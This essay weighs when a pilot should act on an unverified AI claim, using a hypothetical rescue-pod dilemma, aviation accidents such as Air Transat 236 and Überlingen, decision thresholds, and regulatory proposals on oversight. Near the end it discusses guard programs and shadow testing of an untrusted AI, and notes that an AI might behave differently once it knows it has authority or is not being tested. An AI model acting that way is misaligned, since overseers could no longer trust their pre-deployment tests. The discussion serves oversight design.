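Researchers at Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI assistant with pilots in flight. Cassidy Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes an iPad system that searches manuals and checklists and returns guidance within seconds, so a pilot who sees an unfamiliar warning light doesn't have to flip through the pages. The team first staged failures too dangerous to attempt in flight, using a moving simulator at Stanford. Then 24 test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two specially written scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it, so the researchers could compare workload, decisions and the diagnosis of failures that were hard to interpret.

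FlightGlobal reported in January 2026 that the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish them in a paper, so the flights provide no evidence yet about whether the assistant helped. Jorge Cervantes, a captain who took part in the tests, said the tests helped him better understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure.

The flights come closer to the pilot's situation than any of the experiments above, since the participants were professionals in a real aircraft. But they could measure overreliance only if the assistant was sometimes wrong, and neither account mentions deliberate errors. If the assistant was always right, a pilot who followed it blindly would have done as well as one who checked each answer. Its job was also easier to check than the pod verdict, because an assistant that finds a page in a manual can show it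 to the pilot, while no manual aboard the ship lists how much propellant is in the tank.

### Air Transat 236

Most of this research concerns people who trust machines too readily, but crews have also dismissed machines that were right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

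In August 2001, the crew of Air Transat Flight 236 discounted accurate readings about their fuel. The Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 293 passengers and 13 crew. The official account is *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), by Portugal's accident investigators, the GPIAA. The aircraft took off with 46.9 tonnes of fuel, and the plan had allowed 5.5 tonnes more than the regulations required.

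The airline had recently replaced the right engine. According to the FAA's *Airbus A330-243*, the parts did not match, so a fuel line and a hydraulic line interfered with each other until the fuel line cracked. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, adds that a mechanic had objected to returning the aircraft to service with the wrong hydraulic pump.

The first sign of trouble came at 05:03 Universal Time, when the right engine showed an odd combination of high oil pressure and low oil temperature. The flight manual didn't cover it. Albright says the crew concluded that the engine was probably fine and the display was wrong. Later, they received a warning that there was more fuel in the left wing than in the right. Earlier fuel checks had looked normal.

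The standard remedy for a fuel imbalance is to let fuel flow from the fuller side to the emptier one, and the crew did this from memory. But the right side was low because it was leaking, so, as AVweb's *Official Report* puts it, they fed fuel into the leak. The printed checklist contained a caution that might have made them consider a leak. According to the official findings, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, there were several other indications of a significant fuel loss, and the key factor in running out of fuel was the crew's failure to carry out the fuel leak procedure.

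Both engines stopped over the Atlantic. The aircraft glided for about 19 minutes, according to Transat, the airline's parent company, and landed at Lajes in the Azores at 06:45. Everyone survived, but sixteen passengers and two cabin crew were injured in the evacuation, and the landing damaged the fuselage and main landing gear.

It is easy to see why a crew might blame the display. A strange reading that the manual doesn't explain is often a bad sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an oil reading means a real fault only 5 percent of the time. Now a fuel reading on the same side also looks wrong. If there is a real fault, let the chance of that be 20 percent. If the oil sensor alone is bad, the fuel gauge would have to fail separately, so let the chance be 0.1 percent:

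P(real fault) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.01 / 0.01095 ≈ 91 percent

If the two instruments were independent, the second reading should have changed a crew's mind. But suppose that one computer processes both readings, and that a fault in it would disturb the fuel figure 10 percent of the time. The same calculation then puts the chance of a real fault at only about 10 percent. A computer fault is a tempting explanation because it can account for any number of strange readings at once. Before accepting it, a crew needs to know whether the readings pass through the same computer. The system's accuracy matters too, and RVS's *AirTransat A330 Fuel-Loss Incident* reports that this type of Airbus is said to have some of the most accurate fuel reporting in aviation.

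Underreliance is only part of the explanation. The crew did act on one message from the aircraft, the imbalance warning, which was true but described a symptom. FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* says that the aircraft's monitoring system gave no clear warning of a leak. A crew that waits for such a warning is making an error of omission, which is a form of overreliance. Within about an hour, the crew gave too little weight to what their instruments showed and also relied too much on the absence of an alarm.

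The investigators recommended that the system warn the crew when the fuel aboard starts to differ from the amount predicted from the engines' consumption. The pilot can make the same comparison on her own ship using the gauge and the engine log. On Flight 236, it would have shown that the aircraft's total fuel was too low, which an imbalance between two tanks can't explain, since moving fuel from one wing to the other leaves the total unchanged. RVS mentions that before the report came out, many people asked why the crew had not closed the valve between the two sides. With the valve closed, the right engine would still have lost its fuel, but the leak could not have drained the fuel left for the other engine.

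## Choosing what to do when the claim remains unchecked

Even if the crew of Flight 236 had thought a leak unlikely, they could have had a good reason to close the valve between the wings. If there was no leak, closing it would only have left the aircraft out of balance for a while.

The pilot also has to separate the question of how likely it is that the ship can't return with the pod from the question of whether to act on the AI's claim that it can't. She bases her estimate of the likelihood on the AI's record and anything she has managed to check.

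### Acting on a claim without believing it

Doctors often treat a disease they are not sure the patient has. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how a clinician may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. The same clinician may want to be almost certain that a patient has lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is toxic.

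Michael Bratman argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that people plan from what they accept in a particular context as well as from what they believe. The pilot could accept that the pod can't come while she plans the engine burn, and still doubt it. Her doubt would give her a reason to keep looking at the dial on the reserve tank. She might lose that reason if she let her working assumption turn into a belief.

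### Counting lives

Let p be the probability that the AI's claim is true. For now, assume that the ship will certainly get home without the pod.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false | Average number who live |
|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves the pod | 1 lives | 1 lives | 1 |
| She keeps the pod | 0 live | 2 live | 2 × (1 − p) |

If only the number of lives matters, leaving the pod is better when p is above 50 percent. Keeping it would save 0.62 people on average if p is 69 percent, the first figure from the earlier calculation, and 1.3 if p is 35 percent, the figure after she saw the dial.

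Medicine has a general formula for this, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed and which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out in *The threshold model revisited*:

threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is how much better it is to act on the claim if it is true, and H is how much worse it is to act on it if it is false. In the pod example, B and H are each one life, so the threshold is 50 percent.

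The threshold depends on how many lives are at stake. In "The Cold Equations", Barton, Marilyn and the six sick men could all live if the claim about the fuel were false, but all eight would die if it were true and Marilyn stayed. Ejecting her saves the other seven either way, so B is 7, H is 1 and the threshold is 12.5 percent. On this count, Barton should act on the claim even if he thinks it is only 20 percent likely to be true. If the pod held two colleagues instead of one, H would be 2 and the threshold would be 67 percent, so the pilot should not act on a claim she thought was 60 percent likely to be true.

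The threshold also rises if leaving the pod might not save the ship. If the ship has a 90 percent chance of getting home without the pod, the pilot should leave the pod only when p is above 55 percent.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the pilot could find out for certain whether the claim is true, but the delay carried a probability c of killing everyone. If she survives the delay, she saves one person when the claim is true and two when it is false. On average she saves:

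(1 − c) × [p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2] = (1 − c) × (2 − p)

When p is above one half, her alternative is to leave the pod now and save one. The check is therefore worth making if (1 − c) × (2 − p) is more than 1, which means:

c < (1 − p) / (2 − p)

Most checks can be wrong. If a check gives the right answer with probability a, whether or not the claim is true, following it saves (1 − c) × (1 + a − p) people on average, and the limit becomes:

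c < (a − p) / (1 + a − p)

| Probability that the claim is true | Highest risk worth taking for a perfect check | For a check that is right 95% of the time | For a check that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 24% | 21% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% | 5% | none |
| 99% | 1% | none | none |

A check of this kind justifies a risk only if its accuracy exceeds the pilot's confidence in the claim. If p is 90 percent and a check that is right 90 percent of the time contradicts the AI, p falls only to 50 percent, which gives her no reason to change her mind. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same principle to tuberculosis, treating another test as useful only if its result could move the patient's probability of disease across the treatment threshold.

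Another way to check is to search for a plan that works. The search may miss a plan, but if she properly verifies any plan it finds, she won't wrongly conclude that the pod can come. If the search finds half of the plans that exist, then at p = 99 percent it is still worth taking a risk of about 0.5 percent to run it, while the check that is right 95 percent of the time is worth no risk.

Checking can also be a mistake when p is low, because the pilot could keep the pod without checking. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probability thresholds and showed that testing is worthwhile only between them. For a check that is right 90 percent of the time and carries a 2 percent risk, the pilot's thresholds are about 14 and 88 percent. As the risk rises, the thresholds move closer together until they meet. *Should Malaria Treatment Be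 Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* calls the risk at which they meet the maximal test cost. For a perfect check in the pod example, it is a one in three chance of losing everyone.

### Keeping the pod a little longer

The pilot can't undo releasing the pod or throwing out equipment, but losing equipment that neither person needs to survive the trip does much less harm, so she should throw that out first. She can shed 320 kg before the engine has to fire. The ship would then be only 27 kg short of propellant with the pod aboard, and if the gauge reads 0.7 percent too low, it would have enough. If she still had to release the pod, the ship would have about 170 kg of propellant to spare instead of 44, so throwing out the equipment helps whether or not the AI is right.

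She may not have to release the pod before the engine fires, either. Even if she throws out nothing, she can burn about 1,170 kg of propellant with the pod attached, release it, and still reach 1,000 m/s. If she first throws out 320 kg, she can burn about 3,600 of the 4,000 kg of propellant before she has to decide whether to release the pod. Waiting that long leaves no margin, but if she releases the pod after burning 2,000 kg, she has about 20 m/s to spare, more than twice the margin she would have had by obeying the AI at once.

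She would also get new information during the burn. The running engine settles the propellant at the bottom of the tank, where a gauge can measure it more easily, and the ship's acceleration shows whether the engine is performing as the AI assumed. All this depends on being able to release the pod safely partway through the burn.

Economists call the benefit of such a delay quasi-option value. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The idea goes back to work by Claude Henry and by Arrow and Fisher (1974), whose *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* argued for more caution about activities that do irreversible environmental damage.

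A plan like this can be right even if a fully informed pilot would never choose it. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it but won't cure it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A is worth 90 and each of the others averages 0. Jill should prescribe drug A, though she is certain that another drug would be better. Similarly, a pilot who knew that the pod couldn't come would release it before the burn, but the actual pilot doesn't know that.

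Waiting for more information is pointless if none will come, and the delay may itself be irreversible. If the only opportunity to fire the engine passes while she is still thinking, she has in effect chosen for both of them to die. If each minute of delay carried a 1 percent risk of losing everyone, a perfect check would be worth waiting up to 26 minutes for at p = 69 percent, nine minutes at 90 percent and less than one at 99 percent. More often the risk will be close to zero until a particular minute and then rise steeply, so she should decide in advance when to stop checking and what to do if she still doesn't know.

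### Killing on an unverified claim

Counting lives doesn't distinguish killing people from letting them die. Many people think killing is worse and therefore needs better evidence. James Rachels challenged the distinction in 1975 with two cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's.

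Even if the distinction between killing and letting die matters, it isn't obvious which of the two applies to the pod. The pilot would be ending a rescue she had begun herself, which some would call letting die. Barton, by contrast, opened an airlock to remove someone who had been breathing inside the ship.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* rejected the argument that the victims are doomed anyway, which a defender of obedience might also make about the colleague. The case concerned a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft that was about to be used as a weapon. The court held that a person's life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that the state may not authorise killing innocent passengers to save others. It added that officials usually couldn't establish reliably that the passengers were doomed. A pilots'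 association had told the court that interceptors can get only so close, so judgments about the hijackers' aims would generally remain speculative to the end.

The judgment restricts what a state may authorise, so it doesn't settle what a lone pilot may do. But its reasoning affects the threshold. Suppose the wrong of casting someone off is as bad as losing k lives. If this applies only when the colleague could have been saved, the threshold is (1 + k)/(2 + k), or 67 percent when k is 1. If it applies even when the colleague would have died anyway, the threshold is (1 + k)/2. That is 75 percent when k is 0.5, and when k is 1 she should not leave the pod however sure she is.

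Some philosophers would instead set a limit on the risk of wrongly killing someone. Jackson and Michael Smith object that such limits give odd results when risks are combined. In their example, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You may shoot a skier who is doing it deliberately but not one who is unaware of the danger. If each has a 6 percent chance of being unaware and the limit is 10 percent, you may shoot either. But the chance that at least one is unaware is 11.6 percent, so you may not shoot both. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the limit should apply to each person separately. Michael Huemer objects that this would favour exposing many people to a risk just below the limit over exposing one person to a risk just above it.

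Combined risks are a more serious problem for whoever writes a rule for a whole fleet than for the pilot, who has only one pod. If 100 pilots each left a pod when the claim was 95 percent likely to be true, at least one would almost certainly have abandoned somebody unnecessarily.

The best reply to the objection is that it raises the threshold but doesn't remove the need for one. Every action, even driving a friend to the airport, carries some risk of killing an innocent person, so even someone who thinks killing is always wrong has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

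A better argument for keeping the pod is that the pilot is the one it endangers, and she may choose to risk her own life even when p is 70 percent and the count of lives favours leaving. The colleague will die if left behind, so keeping the pod can only improve the colleague's chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that requires people to maximise expected value has little room for acts that are admirable but not required. Barton couldn't make this choice for himself alone, because six men who had no say depended on his arrival.

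### Probabilities that somebody made up

The pilot doesn't know that p is 69 percent, and the decimals in a calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, describes how risk analysis developed from the late 1960s to meet demand from managers and regulators for the most exact knowledge of risks possible. Nobody can supply such knowledge during an emergency.

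Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, defends using invented numbers, though he doesn't claim that his own are objectively correct. In the pod example, the defence works if the pilot uses a range instead of a single figure. If she thinks p is between 60 and 95 percent, counting lives favours leaving the pod at every value in that range. A perfect check with a 2 percent risk is also worth making at every value, because the limit on c falls from 29 percent to 5 percent across the range. A check with a 15 percent risk is worth making at one end of the range but not at the other, so she can't decide on that check from the calculation alone.

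She should be at least as careful about the values she puts in as about the probabilities. In the malaria study in rural Burkina Faso, the threshold for treating adults was 7.1 percent when the researchers counted only deaths. Including costs raised it to 52.5 percent, even with the higher of the values they put on preventing a death.

### Preparing for the worst case

If the pilot can't estimate p at all, she could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the simple table, at worst one person lives if she leaves the pod and nobody lives if she keeps it, so she would leave it. An advantage of this rule is that it would protect her from errors in her own probabilities.

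But under this rule she would leave the pod even if the claim were only 1 percent likely, when keeping the pod would save 1.98 people on average. The rule also can't rank the options if the gauge might read too high, because then everyone might die whichever she chooses. Another rule compares regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice would have been. It gives a tie, because either mistake would lead to one more death.

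Under a more moderate rule, the pilot considers only the probabilities that fit the evidence. If p could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, keeping the pod saves between 0.4 and 1.2 people on average, and a cautious pilot who judges each option by its lowest average would leave it. If p could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, keeping it saves at least 1.4 on average, so she would keep it. Some theories of imprecise probability would allow either choice in the first case.

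The cautious version seems the best of these for the pilot, although it can't account for possibilities she hasn't thought of, such as a tank she has never seen. This limitation is another reason to delay releasing the pod. Basili (1998), in *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, extends the economists' argument to imprecise probabilities and finds that the chance to learn still adds value to preserving what an irreversible act would destroy.

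### Taking advantage of a pilot who obeys

People who know a decision maker's threshold can shape the evidence to meet it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely. Only 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. To get the most convictions, he designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows how he designed it.

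The same could happen on the ship without the AI telling a lie. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rescues are impossible, and a company that wants to save fuel designs a test that reports "impossible" for all 300 and for 300 of the 700 feasible ones. Each "impossible" report then has a 50 percent chance of being true. If pilots obey whenever that chance is at least 50 percent, they abandon 600 pods. Across the 1,000 emergencies, 1,400 people survive, the same number as if every pilot had kept the pod without asking. With an accurate test, 1,700 would have survived.

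Pilots can protect themselves by requiring more certainty before they obey. If the company knew that they would obey only at 75 percent or above, it could issue only 100 false alarms, and 1,600 people would survive. Robertson extends the example to a judge who particularly minds convicting an innocent person, and finds that she is harder to exploit and that the result depends on how precisely the prosecutor knows her attitude.

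This is a good argument against a fixed policy of obeying at 50 percent, but it doesn't show that a pilot should disobey in a particular emergency. If she has already allowed for bias in the test and still thinks the claim is 90 percent likely to be true, disobeying now won't improve that test. The higher threshold helps because the company expects it when designing the test.

### Who answers for the outcome

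Suppose the pilot leaves the pod when her evidence makes the claim 90 percent likely, and investigators later find enough propellant in a tank that no record mentioned. In one sense she ought to have kept the pod, because the colleague would have lived, but in another she did what she ought to have done, given her evidence. We usually blame people based on the second sense. We wouldn't blame Jill for prescribing the safe drug, but we would blame her for gambling on one of the others, even if she picked the cure.

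This clears the pilot of blame only if she couldn't reasonably have found out more. If the tank had a dial beside her seat and a glance at it carried one chance in 1,000 of disaster, she should have looked, since a reliable check is worth a far greater risk when p = 90 percent. Not looking would have been just as careless if the claim had turned out to be true, because she would still have risked abandoning the colleague unnecessarily.

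Other people may be to blame even when she isn't. Koskinen worried that nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque AI, but many of the most likely faults in the pod example are not opaque. Someone left a tank off a list, or hid a safety reserve inside the figure for the route, and had months to notice. In the case of an aircraft carrying only hijackers, the German Federal Constitutional Court held the hijackers responsible for the remaining uncertainty, because they had created the situation and could end it by turning away or landing. Leaving out a tank is far less serious than hijacking an aircraft, but the manufacturer also created an uncertainty that it could easily have removed.

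The court didn't decide how criminal law should treat an official who ordered an aircraft shot down without legal authority. Even if a legislature refuses to authorise an act in advance, a court can still excuse someone who did it in desperate circumstances. Similarly, a space agency could keep "leave the pod if the AI says so" out of its manual but not punish a pilot who left the pod on the AI's advice when there was no time to check it.

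## Checks and rules set before the emergency

A pilot may have only minutes to use a manual that people at a space agency had months to write. Engineers can use that time before the flight to test much of what she can't check during it. They can run the route search on thousands of imaginary trips, compare the propellant gauge with tanks they have weighed, and leave a tank off the AI's list to see how it answers.

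Engineers can only test the emergencies they think of, and emergencies tend to combine several faults. Suppose they list 200 faults. That gives 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 sets of three. At a minute per simulation, one computer would need two weeks to test the pairs and two and a half years to test the sets of three. More computers would shorten this, but the tests would still miss any fault that isn't on the list.

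*DARWIN*, a European project to build a digital co-pilot, gives an idea of what such a list can look like. According to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, four test pilots made four flights in a light aircraft in May 2025. They pretended that they were drowsy or incapacitated, or that a passenger had fallen ill. When a pilot acted incapacitated, the system started an emergency automatic landing. All these emergencies were medical problems with the people aboard. DLR mentions no flight in which the digital co-pilot received bad data, the fault that most worries the pilot with the pod.

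### Simulating a plan before using it

In December 2025, NASA's Mars rover Perseverance made the first drives on another world that an AI had planned. JPL, the laboratory that runs the rover, used Anthropic's Claude models for a job that human planners normally do (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). The AI used orbital images and slope data to identify boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and laid out a path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres two days later.

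Before sending the commands, JPL's engineers ran them through the digital twin and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of data the rover reports about itself. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked where the rover would be and predicted hazards along the route.

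The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made changes that Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, calls minor. Photographs from the ground gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers split the route more precisely there. Because the AI hadn't seen those photographs, the review was an independent check in a way that a simulation built only from the orbital pictures would not have been. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier one, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

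A crew in a hurry would have neither the time nor the specialists to repeat this. The pilot could carry a simulator aboard, but it would use the same propellant reading as the AI.

She could, however, carry the results of simulations that engineers ran before departure. The card below gives the greatest mass, excluding propellant, that her ship can have and still get home. Anyone could have checked it before the emergency, when there was time.

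| Propellant aboard | Return needs 950 m/s | Return needs 1,000 m/s | Return needs 1,050 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900 kg | 10,469 kg | 9,858 kg | 9,306 kg |
| 4,000 kg | 10,737 kg | 10,111 kg | 9,545 kg |
| 4,100 kg | 11,005 kg | 10,364 kg | 9,784 kg |
| 4,200 kg | 11,274 kg | 10,616 kg | 10,022 kg |

With the pod, the ship's mass without propellant is 10,500 kg. She can use the card to confirm that this is too much for 4,000 kg of propellant and a 1,000 m/s return. She can also see, without any arithmetic, that another 200 kg of propellant or a 950 m/s route would be enough to bring the pod. But she can't tell from the card which column applies. Engineers could also tabulate routes by departure date, but if a collision has knocked the ship off its planned path, the right route may not be in their tables.

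### Running a system without authority

Another way to test an AI early is to run it on a real ship without giving it control. The AI receives the ship's readings and records what it would have done, while people or an older program fly the ship. Engineers then compare its decisions with what happened. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to test a system called Solo this way. Such a trial can expose faults that nobody thought to simulate, because the sensors and their failures are real.

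The method is particularly good at revealing when the AI has wrongly called something impossible. If the crew follows the AI's judgment and doesn't try, they usually never find out whether it was wrong. If the AI has no authority, the crew may try anyway, and success would show that the AI was wrong.

Engineers could try this before an emergency. On every routine trip, they could ask the AI whether the ship could get home with another 500 kg aboard, then check its answer against the propellant left on arrival. If the trip took 1,000 m/s and the 10,000 kg ship arrived with at least 142 kg of propellant unused, it could have carried the extra mass. Engineers could also vary the extra mass from trip to trip so that many of the questions were close calls.

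Engineers would need many routine trips to test the AI before giving it authority. To be 95 percent confident that it wrongly rules out fewer than 1 percent of feasible plans, they would need to see it assess 299 feasible plans in a row without calling any of them impossible. For fewer than 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to undamaged ships on ordinary days. If the AI can tell that it has no authority during the tests, it might also behave differently once it does, just as models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

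### Limiting a complex program with a simple one

Engineers can also leave the complex program untrusted and put a simple one between it and the controls, which is a form of run-time assurance. The simple program checks each action the complex one proposes, and if the action breaks a fixed limit, it blocks the action or hands control to a plain backup. The simple program does so little that engineers can test it very thoroughly, or even prove it correct, as with the certificate checkers.

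The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, also called ACAS), which most airliners carry, shows how such limits work. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the crew to climb or descend if one comes too close. The training objectives in ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's aviation agency to its member states, list some fixed limits on these orders. TCAS can't order a descent below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and below about 1,000 feet it can't give orders at all. It also stops giving them while a ground-proximity or windshear warning is active. Because these limits depend only on height or another alarm, they work even if TCAS has completely misjudged the other aircraft's path.

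On the pilot's ship, a short program containing the rocket equation could block any engine burn that would leave too little propellant to get home. But it would not stop a false claim by the AI that rescue is impossible, because there would be no burn to block. The program's designers would also have to make it reject any such claim that comes without a certificate.

Such a guard can also block the right action. If it enforces the 5 m/s reserve, it will block the plan that brings the colleague home in the cabin with 1 m/s to spare. Its designers must therefore decide beforehand whether the pilot can override it. A wrong gauge reading will also make both the guard and the AI wrong.

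### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after their crews obeyed conflicting orders, killing all 71 people aboard. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute almost second by second.

A Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard was flying west to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 carrying cargo and two pilots was flying north to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and for a late Airbus that he was handling at another screen on another frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual warning of conflicts, and nothing on the screen indicated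 that the warning was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone.

Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend. He had barely finished when TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order to descend and told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

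The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and descended too. They reported this 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and didn't register the report. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster, and the copilot spoke up again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

The controller's order came too late to keep the aircraft as far apart as the rules required, but BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

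| The Boeing | The Tupolev | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, as TCAS orders | Climbs, as TCAS orders | They miss each other |
| Stays level, because TCAS gives no order | Descends, as the controller orders | They miss each other |
| Descends, as TCAS orders | Descends, as the controller orders | They collide |

Either TCAS or the air traffic controller could have prevented the collision, but the crews had no shared rule about which to follow, and their documents gave conflicting guidance. The Tupolev's manual forbade manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, but it also described the controller's instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. ICAO's procedures left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement". The Tupolev's crew had completed their TCAS training, but they couldn't practise in simulators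 because these lacked suitable equipment.

Foreseeing an emergency is of little use if the instructions for handling it never reach the cockpit manual. In January 2001, before the collision at Überlingen, two wide-bodied aircraft had nearly collided over Japan. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) points out that in both cases controllers gave instructions that conflicted with TCAS, and crews manoeuvred against its orders. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which its staff were still preparing when the aircraft collided at Überlingen, begins with another such conflict. ICAO had circulated the right answer in 1997, that the pilot should follow TCAS, but had put it in training material attached to a letter.

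### Why crews now follow TCAS

ICAO wrote to its member states within two months of the collision and changed its procedures the following year. The rule is now law in many countries. The British version, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a TCAS order immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under ICAO's procedures, warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. Pilots must follow TCAS even when they think they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives the same advice.

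A rule that requires an experienced captain to obey a device over a human controller and the captain's own eyes needs strong reasons. There are several for TCAS, but few of them apply to the ship's AI.

| | TCAS | The AI on the pilot's ship |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell the crew to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest | Answer almost any question, including how much risk is acceptable |
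| Information | More recent and accurate than the controller's | Better than the pilot's on routes, but possibly worse on what is aboard |
| Coordination | The other aircraft's TCAS gives a complementary order | Nobody else is acting on its advice |
| Cost of obeying a wrong order | Usually a few hundred feet of needless climb or descent | The colleague's life |
| Testing | Years of use in ordinary traffic | Few or no real rescues |

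The strongest reason for a crew to obey a TCAS order is that the order is coordinated with the other aircraft's TCAS. According to ICAO's training objectives, a crew that ignores an order loses its own protection and also limits what the other aircraft's TCAS can do, which leaves that aircraft worse protected than if the disobedient one had no TCAS at all. This reason does not apply to the pilot whose AI tells her to leave the pod, because no second ship depends on her obeying.

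The rule also depends on who has the better information. FlightGlobal reports that crews should trust TCAS first because the controller's radar is slower to update and less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. BFU accepts that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argues that during a TCAS order they have nothing better than TCAS to base it on. This argument is good for an airliner at night with another aircraft approaching at more than 1,200 km/h, but much weaker for a pilot who has just walked past a tank that the AI may not have counted.

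TCAS took years to get right. After operational trials began in the United States in 1990 and Europe in 1991, its developers released a new version to reduce unnecessary alerts, and then another. The aircraft at Überlingen had the second of these and still collided. That version could reverse its orders if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under certain conditions, which its designers had imposed so that frequent reversals wouldn't undermine crews' trust. Those conditions were never met at Überlingen, where both aircraft were descending close together. According to FAA guidance, a later version, 7.1, improved the reversal logic for cases where one aircraft chases the other up or down. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) documents tests of 7.1 in simulated encounters designed to push it to its limits. If a system with one narrow task needed this much revision, it's hard to justify unconditional obedience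 to one that answers questions on everything.

A narrower rule could still make sense on the ship. Its manual might tell the pilot to follow the AI on when to start and stop the engine, a narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly, but let her decide what to throw out. Eurasia Review recommends listing before launch which actions the system may take, which reserves it must not touch and which decisions need fresh approval from people.

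The manual would also need a rule for disagreements between the AI and Earth. An instruction that takes 22 minutes to arrive is based on old data, so there is a case for following the AI on how much propellant is left. Earth may still be the better judge of whether a small margin is worth the risk.

### What regulators ask of AI in cockpits

Europe's rules for AI in aviation are still at the proposal stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

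EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. Three of its demands matter most here:

- **Assurance.** With conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement down to the code that meets it. A trained model has no such code to inspect, so developers also have to show that their data were suitable and that the model copes with conditions it didn't meet in training. EASA calls the part that concerns training "learning assurance".
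- **Explainability.** Users must be able to find out what the system is for, what it assumes and where its limits are. How much explanation they need depends on the situation.
- **Human oversight.** People need a workable role, with training and a way to override the system and recover from its mistakes. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA also advises authorities to ask developers whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and whether the role they give to humans is realistic in those conditions. The developer of the pilot's AI would have trouble showing that her role is realistic, because she officially makes the decision but has only minutes to do it and can't see most of what it depends on.

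EASA's levels of AI are based on who acts, and give little indication of whether a person could have noticed the AI's mistake. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human intervention. An AI that only tells the pilot to leave the pod is at Level 1, the same level as one that finds a page in a manual.

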